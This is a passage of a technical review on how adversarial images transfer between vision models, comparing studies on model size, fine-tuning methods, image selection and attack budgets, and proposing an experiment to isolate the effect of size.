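Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, studied this setting with vision transformers. The attacker doesn't know the private classifier's categories, so there is no label to attack. The method instead changes what the public model computes inside. After block k of the transformer, the attack compares each token for the original image x with the same token for the altered image x′:

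S_k(x, x′) = (1/T) · Σₜ cos( f_k(x)ₜ , f_k(x′)ₜ )

Here f_k(x)ₜ is token t after block k and T is the number of tokens. If S_k is 1, every token still points in its original direction. The attack lowers S_k with the usual many-step loop and ε = 10. Zheng and colleagues average over tokens because joining all 197 would give a vector of 151,296 numbers, and they expect cosines between such long vectors to cluster around the same value.

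The best block to attack depends on how the public model was trained. In a ViT-Base trained with MAE, the similarity fell fastest in blocks 1 to 3. Attacks worked best on blocks 7 to 9 in one trained with DINO, and on blocks 11 and 12 in one trained with labels and heavy image distortion (AugReg).

The method therefore begins with three large steps against the first block. If the similarity there drops below 0.25, it stops. Otherwise, it restarts and attacks all blocks from a third of the way up to the last (blocks 4 to 12 in a ViT-Base). It then picks the four blocks where the similarity fell lowest, restarts again, and attacks only those.

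The attacker does all of this on the public model, so it helps only if the private model reacts the same way. Zheng and colleagues checked this on three ViT-Base models they had fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The lower the similarity an attack reached on the public model, the more often the fine-tuned copy gave a wrong label. They also found that the public and fine-tuned models processed adversarial images more similarly than unaltered ones.

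### Success by ViT size

For the comparison by size, Zheng and colleagues took AugReg models in three sizes and fine-tuned all the weights of each on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, photographs of food, and SVHN, which contains digits from house numbers. They compared their attack with PAP and with an older attack, NRDM, which distorts the features of a single fixed block. The success rates in percent were:

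| Model | Blocks | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Food | SVHN | Average | NRDM average | PAP average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 12 | 92.6 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 81.5 | 93.1 | 74.4 | 16.8 |
| ViT-Base | 12 | 86.1 | 96.0 | 99.7 | 71.2 | 88.3 | 91.2 | 20.7 |
| ViT-Large | 24 | 71.5 | 92.0 | 96.3 | 41.1 | 75.3 | 58.2 | 4.8 |

With the new attack, success falls steadily as the model grows. With NRDM it peaks at ViT-Base.

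The steady fall is less certain than it looks. In their main experiment, Zheng and colleagues also attacked an AugReg ViT-Base with all its weights fine-tuned, and the success rates on the same four datasets averaged 95.1%, not 88.3%. They don't explain the difference. With the higher figure, ViT-Base would be slightly easier to fool than ViT-Small, as it is with NRDM. The PAP figures for ViT-Base are also doubtful, because they are identical to those for a DINO model in the main experiment. The main experiment's PAP figures for the AugReg model average 35.3%.

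The ViT-Large result is more reliable because neither discrepancy affects it. ViT-Large was the hardest to fool under all three attacks, with fooling rates 12 to 18 points below ViT-Small's.

The success rate is the share of all test images that the private classifier gets wrong, including those it would have got wrong without the attack. This could affect the comparison between model sizes, because larger models usually make fewer errors on unaltered images. Zheng and colleagues give clean accuracy only for ViT-Base, but the success rate of the weak PAP attack is a rough upper limit on the clean error of the other models, since PAP is unlikely to have corrected many mistakes. Subtracting the PAP rates from the success rates leaves 76.3% for ViT-Small and 70.5% for ViT-Large, which narrows the gap from about 18 points to about 6. But on this estimate ViT-Small also classified fewer unaltered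 images correctly, and the attack caused errors on about 92% of those, compared with 74% for ViT-Large.

The dataset matters much more. ViT-Large's advantage over ViT-Small is 2.5 points on food, 7 on CIFAR-100, 21 on CIFAR-10 and 40 on SVHN. Part of the reason is that on food, both models' error rates are close to the 99% expected from random guessing among about 100 categories, which leaves little room for a difference. An average over other datasets could have made the effect of model size look far larger or far smaller.

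### Why a larger pair might be harder to fool

It is tempting to conclude that larger targets are more robust, but the source grew along with the target. Write S and L for the small and large public models, and S′ and L′ for their private descendants. In the additive model of source strength A, vulnerability V and affinity C, the difference between the two success rates is

rate(L → L′) − rate(S → S′) = [A(L) − A(S)] + [V(L′) − V(S′)] + [C(L, L′) − C(S, S′)]

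ViT-Large could do better against this attack because it is a weaker source of adversarial images, because the model fine-tuned from it is a harder target, or because fine-tuning moved that model further from the public one. The experiment measures only their combined effect.

There is some evidence that the features of larger models are harder to disturb. Pulfer and colleagues found that direct attacks on features worked better on smaller models, which they attribute to those models' shorter feature vectors. But the pattern doesn't hold at every perturbation budget, since Silva and colleagues fooled ViT-L/14 as often as ViT-B/16 with ε = 2.

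A second explanation concerns depth. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) attacked models fine-tuned from Segment Anything, Meta's public model for outlining objects. They treat the network as a chain of modules and show that the public model's gradient differs from the one the attacker would need, because fine-tuning changes the modules. By the chain rule, a gradient is a product with one factor for each module, so the differences can build up along the chain. They add noise to the gradients to imitate the unknown changes, and start from a pattern that already disturbs most images.

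If such departures do build up, a transformer with 24 blocks should lose more transfer than one with 12. That would fit the sizes Zheng and colleagues tested, where ViT-Small and ViT-Base have the same depth and only ViT-Large is deeper. Their attack could also be weaker on a deep model because it always attacks four blocks, which is a third of the blocks in ViT-Base but a sixth in ViT-Large. Running the attack on eight blocks of ViT-Large would be an easy way to check this.

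### Full fine-tuning and lighter adaptation

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Lighter methods freeze the public model and train small additions to it. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. A rank-8 LoRA update to a 768 by 768 matrix in a ViT-Base has only 12,288 numbers, compared with 589,824 weights in the matrix itself. AdaptFormer attaches small side branches to the two-layer network in each block.

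One would expect an attacker to do better against lighter adaptation, because more of the public model survives. Zheng and colleagues compared the methods on ViT-Bases and ten datasets, which also included cars, birds, aircraft and pets. Their attack's average success rates, in percent, were:

| Training of the public model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | 96.4 | 95.8 | 95.2 |
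| MAE | 94.8 | 95.6 | 94.9 |
| DINO | 88.1 | 94.3 | 95.9 |
| Average | 93.1 | 95.2 | 95.3 |

They conclude that lighter methods leave the private classifier more vulnerable. This holds on average, but nearly all of the difference comes from DINO, and the AugReg models show a slight difference in the opposite direction. Much of the DINO difference comes from one dataset, SVHN, where the attack fooled the fully fine-tuned model 37.1% of the time and the one with AdaptFormer 90.3% of the time. That 53-point gap between models of the same size is larger than the 40-point gap between ViT-Small and ViT-Large on the same dataset.

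They found a clearer difference with a public model that had already gone through adversarial training. Success fell below 30% against fully fine-tuned copies and below 45% against copies tuned with LoRA, and LoRA was worse by almost 10 points. The owner of the private classifier can also use adversarial training during fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, three ViT-Bases that Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned on their own adversarial images, with a budget of only 4, kept 88% to 95% accuracy against the attack at its full budget of 10. They lost 2 to 10 points of accuracy on unaltered images.

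### A much larger effect in 2025

Pulfer and colleagues ran a similar test and got a very different answer. They fine-tuned three public ViT-Bases on ImageNet and attacked them with images made on the original versions. The accuracies that remained on ten easy categories, in percent, were:

| Public model | Only a new final layer | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
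| MAE | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |

LoRA gave almost no protection against the attack, but full fine-tuning nearly stopped it. The attack could have lowered the accuracy of the fully fine-tuned DINOv2 by at most 7.6 points. Zheng and colleagues, however, fooled fully fine-tuned models 93.1% of the time.

The difference in allowed distortion probably explains a good part of the conflict. Pulfer and colleagues limited the root mean square deviation to 2.55 grey levels, while a budget of ε = 10 allows up to 10. They also attacked only the last block, while Zheng and colleagues searched for the most vulnerable blocks. Fine-tuning on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet may also take a model further from its starting point than fine-tuning on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it is still unclear how much full fine-tuning protects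 a model at ε = 10 after long training.

In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 classifiers from 21 public models on four datasets, training either all the weights or only one or three new final layers. They attacked each classifier with images made on other classifiers from the same public model, and separately with images made on the public model alone.

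The success of attacks made on sibling classifiers depended most on whether the attacker had tuned the sibling in the same way as the target, and least on the number of new layers. Retraining all the target's weights greatly weakened these attacks. The attack on the public model alone did better than almost all of them, and Arakelyan and colleagues describe it as effective however the owner had tuned the target. They also report that it beat a strong attack that queries the target, but they allowed that attack only ten queries per image, whereas Maho and colleagues had allowed 2,000.

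The 21 public models include a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101 both trained with SimCLR, which would have made a good test of depth. But Arakelyan and colleagues average their main results over the public models, so those results don't show how the two compare.

### Larger and newer public models

ViT-Large is the largest fully fine-tuned classifier in any of these comparisons. Work on larger systems has moved to other tasks. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) attacked OpenVLA, a robot-control model with about 7 billion parameters, by placing a visible patch in its camera image. The robot completed 33% to 41% of its tasks, depending on the attack, when the patches were made on OpenVLA's direct ancestor. It completed 44% or 45% when they were made on a relative that shares OpenVLA's language model but not its image encoder. Patches made on an unrelated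 model had little more effect than a random patch. A model of this size is clearly vulnerable to patches made on its ancestor, but one target can't show how attack success changes with size.

Newer classification work has mostly used small models. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to alter photographs so that a public encoder gives them the same features as one image of the attacker's choice. A classifier built on that encoder should then give the altered photographs the same label as the chosen image. Their ten encoders are all ResNet-18s trained with different methods. When the attacker trained the network on CIFAR-10 and the target classified photographs of animals, the success rate ranged from 21% for an encoder trained with MoCo v3 to 98% for one trained with SupCon.

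### Why these rates belong in a separate column

The 93% success rate from a public ViT-Base to its descendant and the 30% rate between two unrelated networks measure different things. A descendant inherits most of its weights from the source, so the two models are nearly as similar as they can be. By comparison, Hwang and colleagues trained two ResNet-50s identically from different random starting weights, and adversarial images made on one fooled the other only 69% of the time, at a slightly smaller budget.

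Pulfer and colleagues allow a more direct comparison because they use the same MSN ViT-Base in both settings. Adversarial images made on MSN reduced the accuracy of a copy fine-tuned with LoRA to 14.0%. Images made on iBOT, a separately trained ViT-Base, reduced the MSN classifier's accuracy only to 75.1%, although their distortion was two and a half times as large. Shared weights therefore mattered far more than the extra distortion.

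The scoring also differs. Zheng and colleagues count an attack as successful even if the target already mislabeled the unaltered image, and their fully fine-tuned AugReg ViT-Base mislabels 40% of unaltered aircraft photographs. Many of the studies of independently trained networks first discard the images that the target gets wrong. ViT-Large's 75.3% is not directly comparable with the 12.8% at which Naseer and colleagues fooled a ViT-Large using images made on VGG-19, because the sources, budgets, datasets and definitions of success all differ.

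## How image choice, attack settings and chance affect the results

Two studies that count successes in the same way can still report different transfer rates for the same pair of networks, because the rates depend on the photographs, the attack's settings and the random numbers that start a network's training. Some of these factors can change the rate by more than the few percentage points that often separate a small source network from a large one.

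### Fragile and hard photographs

Most transfer studies draw a random sample of ImageNet validation images, often 1,000. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much the choice of images matters. They used the 19,025 images (38% of the validation set) that all seven of their classifiers labelled correctly. On each source network they ran PGD for 50 steps with ε = 38, aiming for a random wrong label. They counted a transfer if the other network gave any wrong label at any step.

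They then split the images in two. On 9,615 fragile images, plain noise or a change of contrast within the same budget was enough to make at least one of the seven networks err. The other 9,410 images, the hard ones, withstood this. Some of the PGD transfer rates, in percent, were:

| Source and target | All images | Fragile images | Hard images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L to ViT-B | 67 | 81 | 53 |
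| ViT-B to ViT-L | 45 | 59 | 30 |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | 32 | 51 | 15 |
| VGG-16 to ResNet-50 | 18 | 32 | 7 |
| ResNet-50 to AlexNet | 23 | 43 | 6 |
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 13 | 22 | 5 |

The direction gap between the two transformers is 22 or 23 points regardless of the images used. Between ResNet-50 and the much shallower AlexNet, the gap is 21 points on fragile images but 1 point on hard ones. Part of this difference arises because the noise test mostly selects images on which the older networks are unsure. Gaussian noise changed SqueezeNet's label on 36% of the images and AlexNet's on 19%, but each transformer's on only 3%.

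The stable gap between the transformers is also far larger than the 1.8 points that Mahmood and colleagues measured between a ViT-L and a ViT-B. Their transfer rates were close to 90% in both directions, which left little room for a gap, and they counted any wrong label as a success. With the C&W attack, Ozbulak and colleagues found a gap of 12 points for the same pair. The gap between the same two networks can therefore be anywhere from about 2 to 22 points, depending on the attack.

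### How far a random sample can stray

To imitate the usual practice, Ozbulak and colleagues drew 1,000 of their images at random, recorded the transfer rate, and repeated this 10,000 times. The rate from ViT-B to ViT-L ranged from 38.7% to 51.2%, with an average of 44.7%. They stress the 12.5-point spread, but it is the distance between the luckiest and unluckiest of 10,000 draws. The ordinary standard error is

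√( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.447 · 0.553 / 1,000 ) ≈ 1.6 points

and a range of about four standard errors on either side is what chance alone would produce in so many draws. Two studies that each pick their own 1,000 images would usually land within 4 or 5 points of each other.

The gap between the two transformers remains in every draw. The lowest rate from ViT-L to ViT-B in any draw was 61.7%, above the highest rate from ViT-B to ViT-L. But DenseNet-121 fooled ResNet-50 on 29.4% of images and ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121 on 27.7%, and the ranges for these two rates overlap almost completely.

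Most studies test both directions on the same photographs, which reduces the noise. Write b for the share of images that transfer only from large to small, and c for the share that transfer only from small to large. The direction gap is b − c, and its standard error is

√( (b + c − (b − c)²) / n )

If the two directions give different outcomes on 20% of the images and the gap between their success rates is small, the standard error of the gap is about 1.4 points with 1,000 images and 0.6 with 5,000. The gaps of 5 to 14 points that Wu and colleagues found in ResNets and DenseNets with 5,000 images are therefore too large to be explained by the chance choice of images, but a 2-point gap from 1,000 images could be.

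### Keeping only what every network gets right

Ozbulak and colleagues discarded any image that at least one of their networks misclassified, and many other studies do the same. This keeps a target's ordinary mistakes out of the transfer rate, but it also selects images that are easy to classify. How easy they are depends largely on the weakest network. AlexNet classifies about 57% of the validation images correctly, so including it removes at least 43% of them. A large modern network classifies many of the removed images correctly, but by a narrow margin.

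Keeping only the images that every network classifies correctly affects small and large networks unequally. Suppose that a large network classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, a small one classifies 57 correctly, and the large one is right on all of those 57. The rule then removes 23 of the large network's correct images, probably those on which it is least certain, and none of the small network's. If adversarial images made on the small network fool the large one on 30% of the 57 and 60% of the 23, the transfer rate is 39% over all 80 images but 30% after the rule. The rate from large to small doesn't change, so the gap between the two directions grows by 9 points. These numbers are invented, but the same effect could occur in any study that includes an old or very small network.

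Ozbulak and colleagues' results for the two transformers fit the example. They ranked images by the ratio of the second-highest probability to the highest, which is near 1 when a network gives its top two labels similar probabilities. In the tenth of images with the highest ratios, the average rate was 86.0% from ViT-L to ViT-B and 72.8% the other way, a gap of 13 points. In the tenth with the lowest ratios, the rates were 52.6% and 27.5%, a gap of 25 points. The larger transformer thus had a bigger advantage on images that are easy to classify, which are also harder to attack.

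A study can limit the problem by filtering images separately for each pair of networks, or by reporting rates side by side for images classified with high and low confidence.

### Two copies of the same source

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, tested how much a source's random starting weights matter. They trained 102 VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in these weights, and used two as sources and 100 as targets. For each of 100 photographs, they made 100 adversarial images on each source with identical attack settings, then compared the outcomes of matching images.

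The two sources agreed on 80% of outcomes in the untargeted case, but agreement fell to 27% when Katzir and Elovici removed the images that fooled no target. They conclude that an attacker can't predict whether a particular adversarial image will fool a particular target, even when the attacker knows the target's architecture, training data and training method.

Comparisons of size depend more on the average transfer rate than on any single image, and the 80% agreement is only indirect evidence about that average. Two sources that disagree on 20% of outcomes have the same average rate if the disagreements split evenly. If they split 12 to 8, the averages differ by 4 points, close to the 4.9-point gap between DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 in Wu and colleagues' matrix. Katzir and Elovici don't report the split, so retraining could produce a difference of this size, but their experiment doesn't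 show that it does.

Their attack also follows the source's decision boundary closely, so its images only just fool the source. Images that go further past the boundary might depend less on the starting weights.

An adversarial image's chance of fooling a target had a standard deviation of 0.45 across all the images but only 0.19 among images made from the same photograph, so most of the variation comes from the choice of photograph. By a rough calculation, the 10,000 adversarial images made on one source model carry about as much information as 120 independent ones.

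### Step counts and overfitting

*SoK* (2023) reviews how researchers evaluate attacks on networks they can't inspect. It ran each attack for 30 minutes per batch of images, rather than for a fixed number of steps (usually ten), and measured success after every step. More steps helped in most cases, but an attacker can't know the best stopping point in advance. The review recommends comparing attacks at equal running time instead of equal step counts. This would also change comparisons between small and large source models, because a step takes longer on a ResNet-152 than on a ResNet-18, so the smaller model would get more steps.

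Extra steps can also do harm, because the attack may overfit the image to the source. In the 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that FGSM, with its single step, beat the plain ten-step attack on all seven ordinary networks other than the source, by 2 to 18 points. The table gives the benchmark's rates from ResNet-50 at ε = 16, in percent, averaged over three convolutional targets (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin):

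| Attack from ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 49.2 | 45.2 | 16.0 |
| Ten plain steps | 99.6 | 29.3 | 12.3 |
| Ten steps, momentum | 99.9 | 49.6 | 22.8 |
| Momentum, random resizing | 98.7 | 64.8 | 40.5 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 93.6 | 81.6 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.7 | 94.8 |

MEF searches for adversarial images in flat regions of the loss surface, where small shifts hardly lower the loss. Convolutional targets are 29 points easier to fool than transformers with FGSM, but only 4 points easier with OPS. A study that used only OPS would find almost no effect of family, for the same reason that Su and colleagues' very large budget hid any differences within families. Size effects are usually smaller, so they would be hidden even more easily.

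Wang and colleagues also point to two details that can differ unnoticed between studies. The ResNets in PyTorch's library now come with newer weights, trained with stronger image distortion, that make them more robust, so two studies of "ResNet-50" may have attacked different networks. Also, some studies test adversarial images as unrounded numbers, while a real attacker has to save them as image files, which rounds every pixel value. Rounding moves a value by at most half a step, so it should matter little at ε = 16 but could matter at ε = 1 or 2.

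### Resizing between networks

When source and target take images of different sizes, the adversarial image has to be resized. Shrinking an image from 512 to 224 pixels on a side merges about five original pixels into each new one. If the changes to those five pixels had independent signs, they would partly cancel, and a typical change of 16 steps would fall to about 7. Real changes are more alike in neighbouring pixels, so the loss is probably smaller, but it may help explain why Mahmood and colleagues' 512-pixel ViT-L was a much weaker source against ResNet-50 than the 224-pixel version.

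Resizing probably weakens adversarial images more when they pass from a larger EfficientNet to a smaller one than in the other direction. Larger EfficientNets take larger images, so these adversarial images must be shrunk, which cancels more of the adversarial changes than enlarging does, although enlarging blurs them. Resizing should therefore make large networks look like worse sources than they are. A simple control would be to shrink each adversarial image, enlarge it again, and check whether it still fools the network it was made on. The 2026 benchmark avoids this problem by scaling every photograph to 224 pixels before the attack.

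### The budget and the goal of the attack

A budget of 16 was once the standard, but Zheng, Wu and colleagues report that recent attacks and benchmarks have moved to 8 and even 4, because strong attacks now find 16 relatively easy. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that the older protocol overstates transfer, because untargeted attacks at ε = 16 can succeed just by damaging the image. They repeated the usual test with ResNet-50 as the source and ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B as targets, then made it stricter. They used 500 images that every network classified correctly. The average transfer rates, in percent, were:

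| Attack from ResNet-50 | Untargeted, ε = 16 | Untargeted, ε = 4 | Targeted, ε = 16 | Targeted, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEF | 49.4 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| OPS | 71.9 | 14.3 | 11.7 | 0.3 |

With the budget of 4, OPS still fooled ResNet-50 itself on 96.4% of images, so the failure was in transfer. The fall from 71.9% to 14.3% doesn't prove that image damage caused the difference, because a smaller budget also makes it harder for the attack to exploit any weakness the models share. Random noise at ε = 16 would have tested the effect of image damage directly.

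Their criticism concerns the attack's budget and goal, and they also use a single source in their stricter tests, but their results show how much the choice of source matters. OPS images made on ConvNeXt-B fooled the other three networks 95.5% of the time on average at ε = 16. Against ViT-B, replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-B as the source raised the rate from 65.0% to 92.8%. ConvNeXt-B is larger than ResNet-50, but it also has a newer design and a different training recipe, so the 28-point increase can't be attributed to size.

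The two 2026 studies report different results even where their settings look the same. With ResNet-50 as the source, ε = 16 and ten steps, OPS fooled a ViT 90.6% of the time in the benchmark but 65.0% of the time in the study by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, who ran the benchmark's public attack code. One likely reason is that they dropped every image that any of their networks misclassified, while the benchmark's formula counts all errors on the adversarial images. Different source or target weights may also contribute. The 26-point difference is larger than almost every effect of network size in the literature, so rates from separate studies are a poor basis for comparing small and large networks.

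### What changes along with size

Larger public networks are usually also more accurate, newer, and trained differently, and each of these differences can change transfer by itself. Matching networks by accuracy, as Hwang and colleagues did, removes one difference but excludes most of the smallest and largest networks.

Comparing networks of equal accuracy also leaves out part of the effect of size. If extra layers make a network more accurate, and accuracy makes it a better source, then that gain is part of what size does. An attacker choosing between a small and a large public network wants to know the whole effect, while a researcher studying why transfer happens may want to separate the part due to accuracy from the rest. Stopping the larger network's training early to equalise accuracy doesn't help, because Benz and colleagues found that the length of training also changes transfer.

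Using the same training recipe for every model size can also bias the comparison, because a recipe that suits one size can leave another poorly trained. This happened to the ViT-Large that Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet alone. Repeating the comparison with a second recipe can test whether the ordering holds.

### An experiment that would isolate size

The following design would separate size from most of these influences:

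1. Choose one family and change one measure of size at a time. ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers share a block type and differ in depth. ResNet-50s with one, two and three times the usual number of channels differ in width. Every network takes 224-pixel images.
2. Train all of them on the same data with the same recipe, and record their accuracy without adjusting it.
3. Train at least five copies of each size from different starting weights. With five sizes (the ordinary ResNet-50 belongs to both series), that makes 25 networks.
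4. Attack every network and test the images on every other one, which gives 600 ordered pairs. Pairs of the same size show how well images transfer when only the starting weights differ.
5. Add a few fixed targets from other families, so that the same images also give a fixed-target comparison.
6. Use budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 and save the images after 1, 10 and 100 steps, with one plain attack and one that averages gradients. Report the whole curve, because rates near 0% or 100% hide gaps.
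7. Use the same 5,000 photographs throughout. Score them once for each pair and once on the set that every network gets right, and test random noise at each budget.

The copies matter more than the photographs. In the additive model, the direction gap between a large network L and a small one S is d(L) − d(S), where d is a network's source strength minus its vulnerability. If d varies among copies of one size with a standard deviation of σ, and there are n copies of each size, the average gap has a standard error of

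σ · √( 2 / n )

The formula doesn't include the number of photographs, because testing on more of them only gives a more exact measurement of the same copies. If σ were 2 points, the standard error of a gap would be 2.8 points with one large and one small network, and 1.3 points with five copies of each. Nearly all the direction gaps in the ImageNet studies come from one network of each size.

Ozbulak and colleagues, Katzir and Elovici, and the two groups in 2026 did not run such an experiment, but earlier work covers parts of it. Wu and colleagues tested every ordered pair of depths on digits and CIFAR-10, but with only one network at each depth. Mahmood and colleagues used the second copies of their CIFAR networks only to test transfer between copies. Hwang and colleagues retrained ResNet-50s and ViT-Smalls, which cover only one size in each family, and their score doesn't distinguish the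 direction of transfer. Scoring the directions separately for their 21 ResNet-50s would give a first estimate of σ without training any new networks.
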